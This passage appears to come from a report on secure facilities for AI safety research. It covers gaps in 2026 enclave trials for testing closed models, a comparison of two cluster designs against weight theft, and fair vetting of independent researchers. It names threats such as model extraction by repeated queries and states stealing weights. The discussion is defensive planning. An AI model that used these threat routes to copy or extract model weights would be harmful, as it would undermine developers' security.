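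The 2026 trials protected a real closed model and a real private test at the same time, but they left several gaps. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild all of the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprint. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's own service signed and checked the report on what was running, so AVERI was still trusting the company that the enclave was supposed to keep from seeing its questions.

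The trials used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next. They also found that legal agreements and code review now took more effort than computing. An enclave doesn't stop a tester from learning about a model through its answers, and Schnabl and colleagues list extraction by repeated questions as a remaining weakness. The trials covered only questions and answers, but a researcher studying how a model reasons also has to record what happens inside it.

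### One cluster, designed twice

Suppose a university has 16 servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The first design hosts only published models. The second also hosts one closed model with a trillion weights, which take up a terabyte at 8 bits each and so need two of the servers.

| | Published models only | One closed model added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker to plan for | Dishonest users, criminals with stolen logins | States, and employees working for them |
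| Security level | About SL2 | At least SL3 for the two servers, and SL4 or higher to keep out states |
| Connection to the outside | Ordinary, with alerts for unusual use | 1 megabit a second, through one monitored gateway |
| Who gets an account | Anyone with a confirmed identity and a suitable project | Named people, after screening, for a fixed period |
| What can leave | Everything except listed dangerous products | Only results that somebody has checked |
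| Worst likely loss | Computing time, private data or one dangerous altered model | A permanent copy of a secret model |

The first design consists mostly of routine precautions. The university needs security keys, expiring accounts, spending limits, servers that are cleaned between projects, and a short list of products that have to stay. Projects with patient records follow the Five Safes, and the rest can work much as they would on any other cluster.

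In the second design, the two servers need their own network, storage and administrators. Otherwise somebody who broke into an ordinary student account could try to reach the closed model from there, so the university would have to protect all 16 servers to the higher standard. Staffing may be harder than buying equipment. If two people must approve every important operation, a team of three administrators can't cover nights and holidays.

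The slow connection would also change how researchers work. Suppose the model has 60 layers, and each outputs 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. Recording all of them would produce 1.2 megabytes per token, which would take almost ten seconds to send at 1 megabit a second. A recording of a million tokens would be larger than the model. Researchers would have to analyse the recordings on the two servers and take away only graphs and summary figures that had been checked.

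An enclave could in principle remove the need to trust the administrators, but nobody has shown one working at this scale. The model needs at least 13 chips just to hold its weights, and the 2026 trials used a single chip.

For most facilities, the second design isn't worth the trouble. Published models are only months behind closed ones, so they are good enough for most research on how models deceive or how well safeguards survive retraining. Researchers need a closed model mainly when they want to know whether that particular model is safe. They can usually test it on the developer's servers, through an enclave if necessary, without creating another copy that could be stolen.

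### Vetting and independent researchers

Strict vetting could exclude the people a shared facility is meant to help. Researchers at large companies have their own chips, and well-known professors can get grants. A researcher without a university affiliation, or one whose work embarrasses AI companies, may have no other access to chips and may also look riskiest to a cautious committee.

Health research gives some reason to worry. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research, and appealing is hard or impossible.

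For virus data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear written rules, guaranteed deadlines, appeals to an independent body, and public money for a secure system that small laboratories can use. They would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. They also want the rules enforced by a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor run by their funders. At an AI facility, that would mean neither the developer of a closed model nor the company that donated the chips could choose who tests the model.

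These measures would make vetting fairer, but each costs money, and a facility with ten servers can't run an appeals tribunal. It can save effort by vetting applicants less strictly when there is less to protect. A newcomer who wants to study a published model could get a small allocation after confirming their identity and providing a reference from another researcher, then get more after producing something useful. A small allocation could still be enough for an attack, but it limits what the facility can lose.

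Closed models justify more vetting, though better technology could reduce the amount needed. A tester who sends questions into an enclave never holds the weights, so the developer has less reason to ask where the tester works or whom they know. For now, the legal agreements and code review that Trask and colleagues describe would favour organisations with lawyers and engineers.

If a facility has only published models, strict vetting would do little to stop attackers, because they can rent a server elsewhere. It would mostly prevent safety research by honest researchers who can't afford to rent one.
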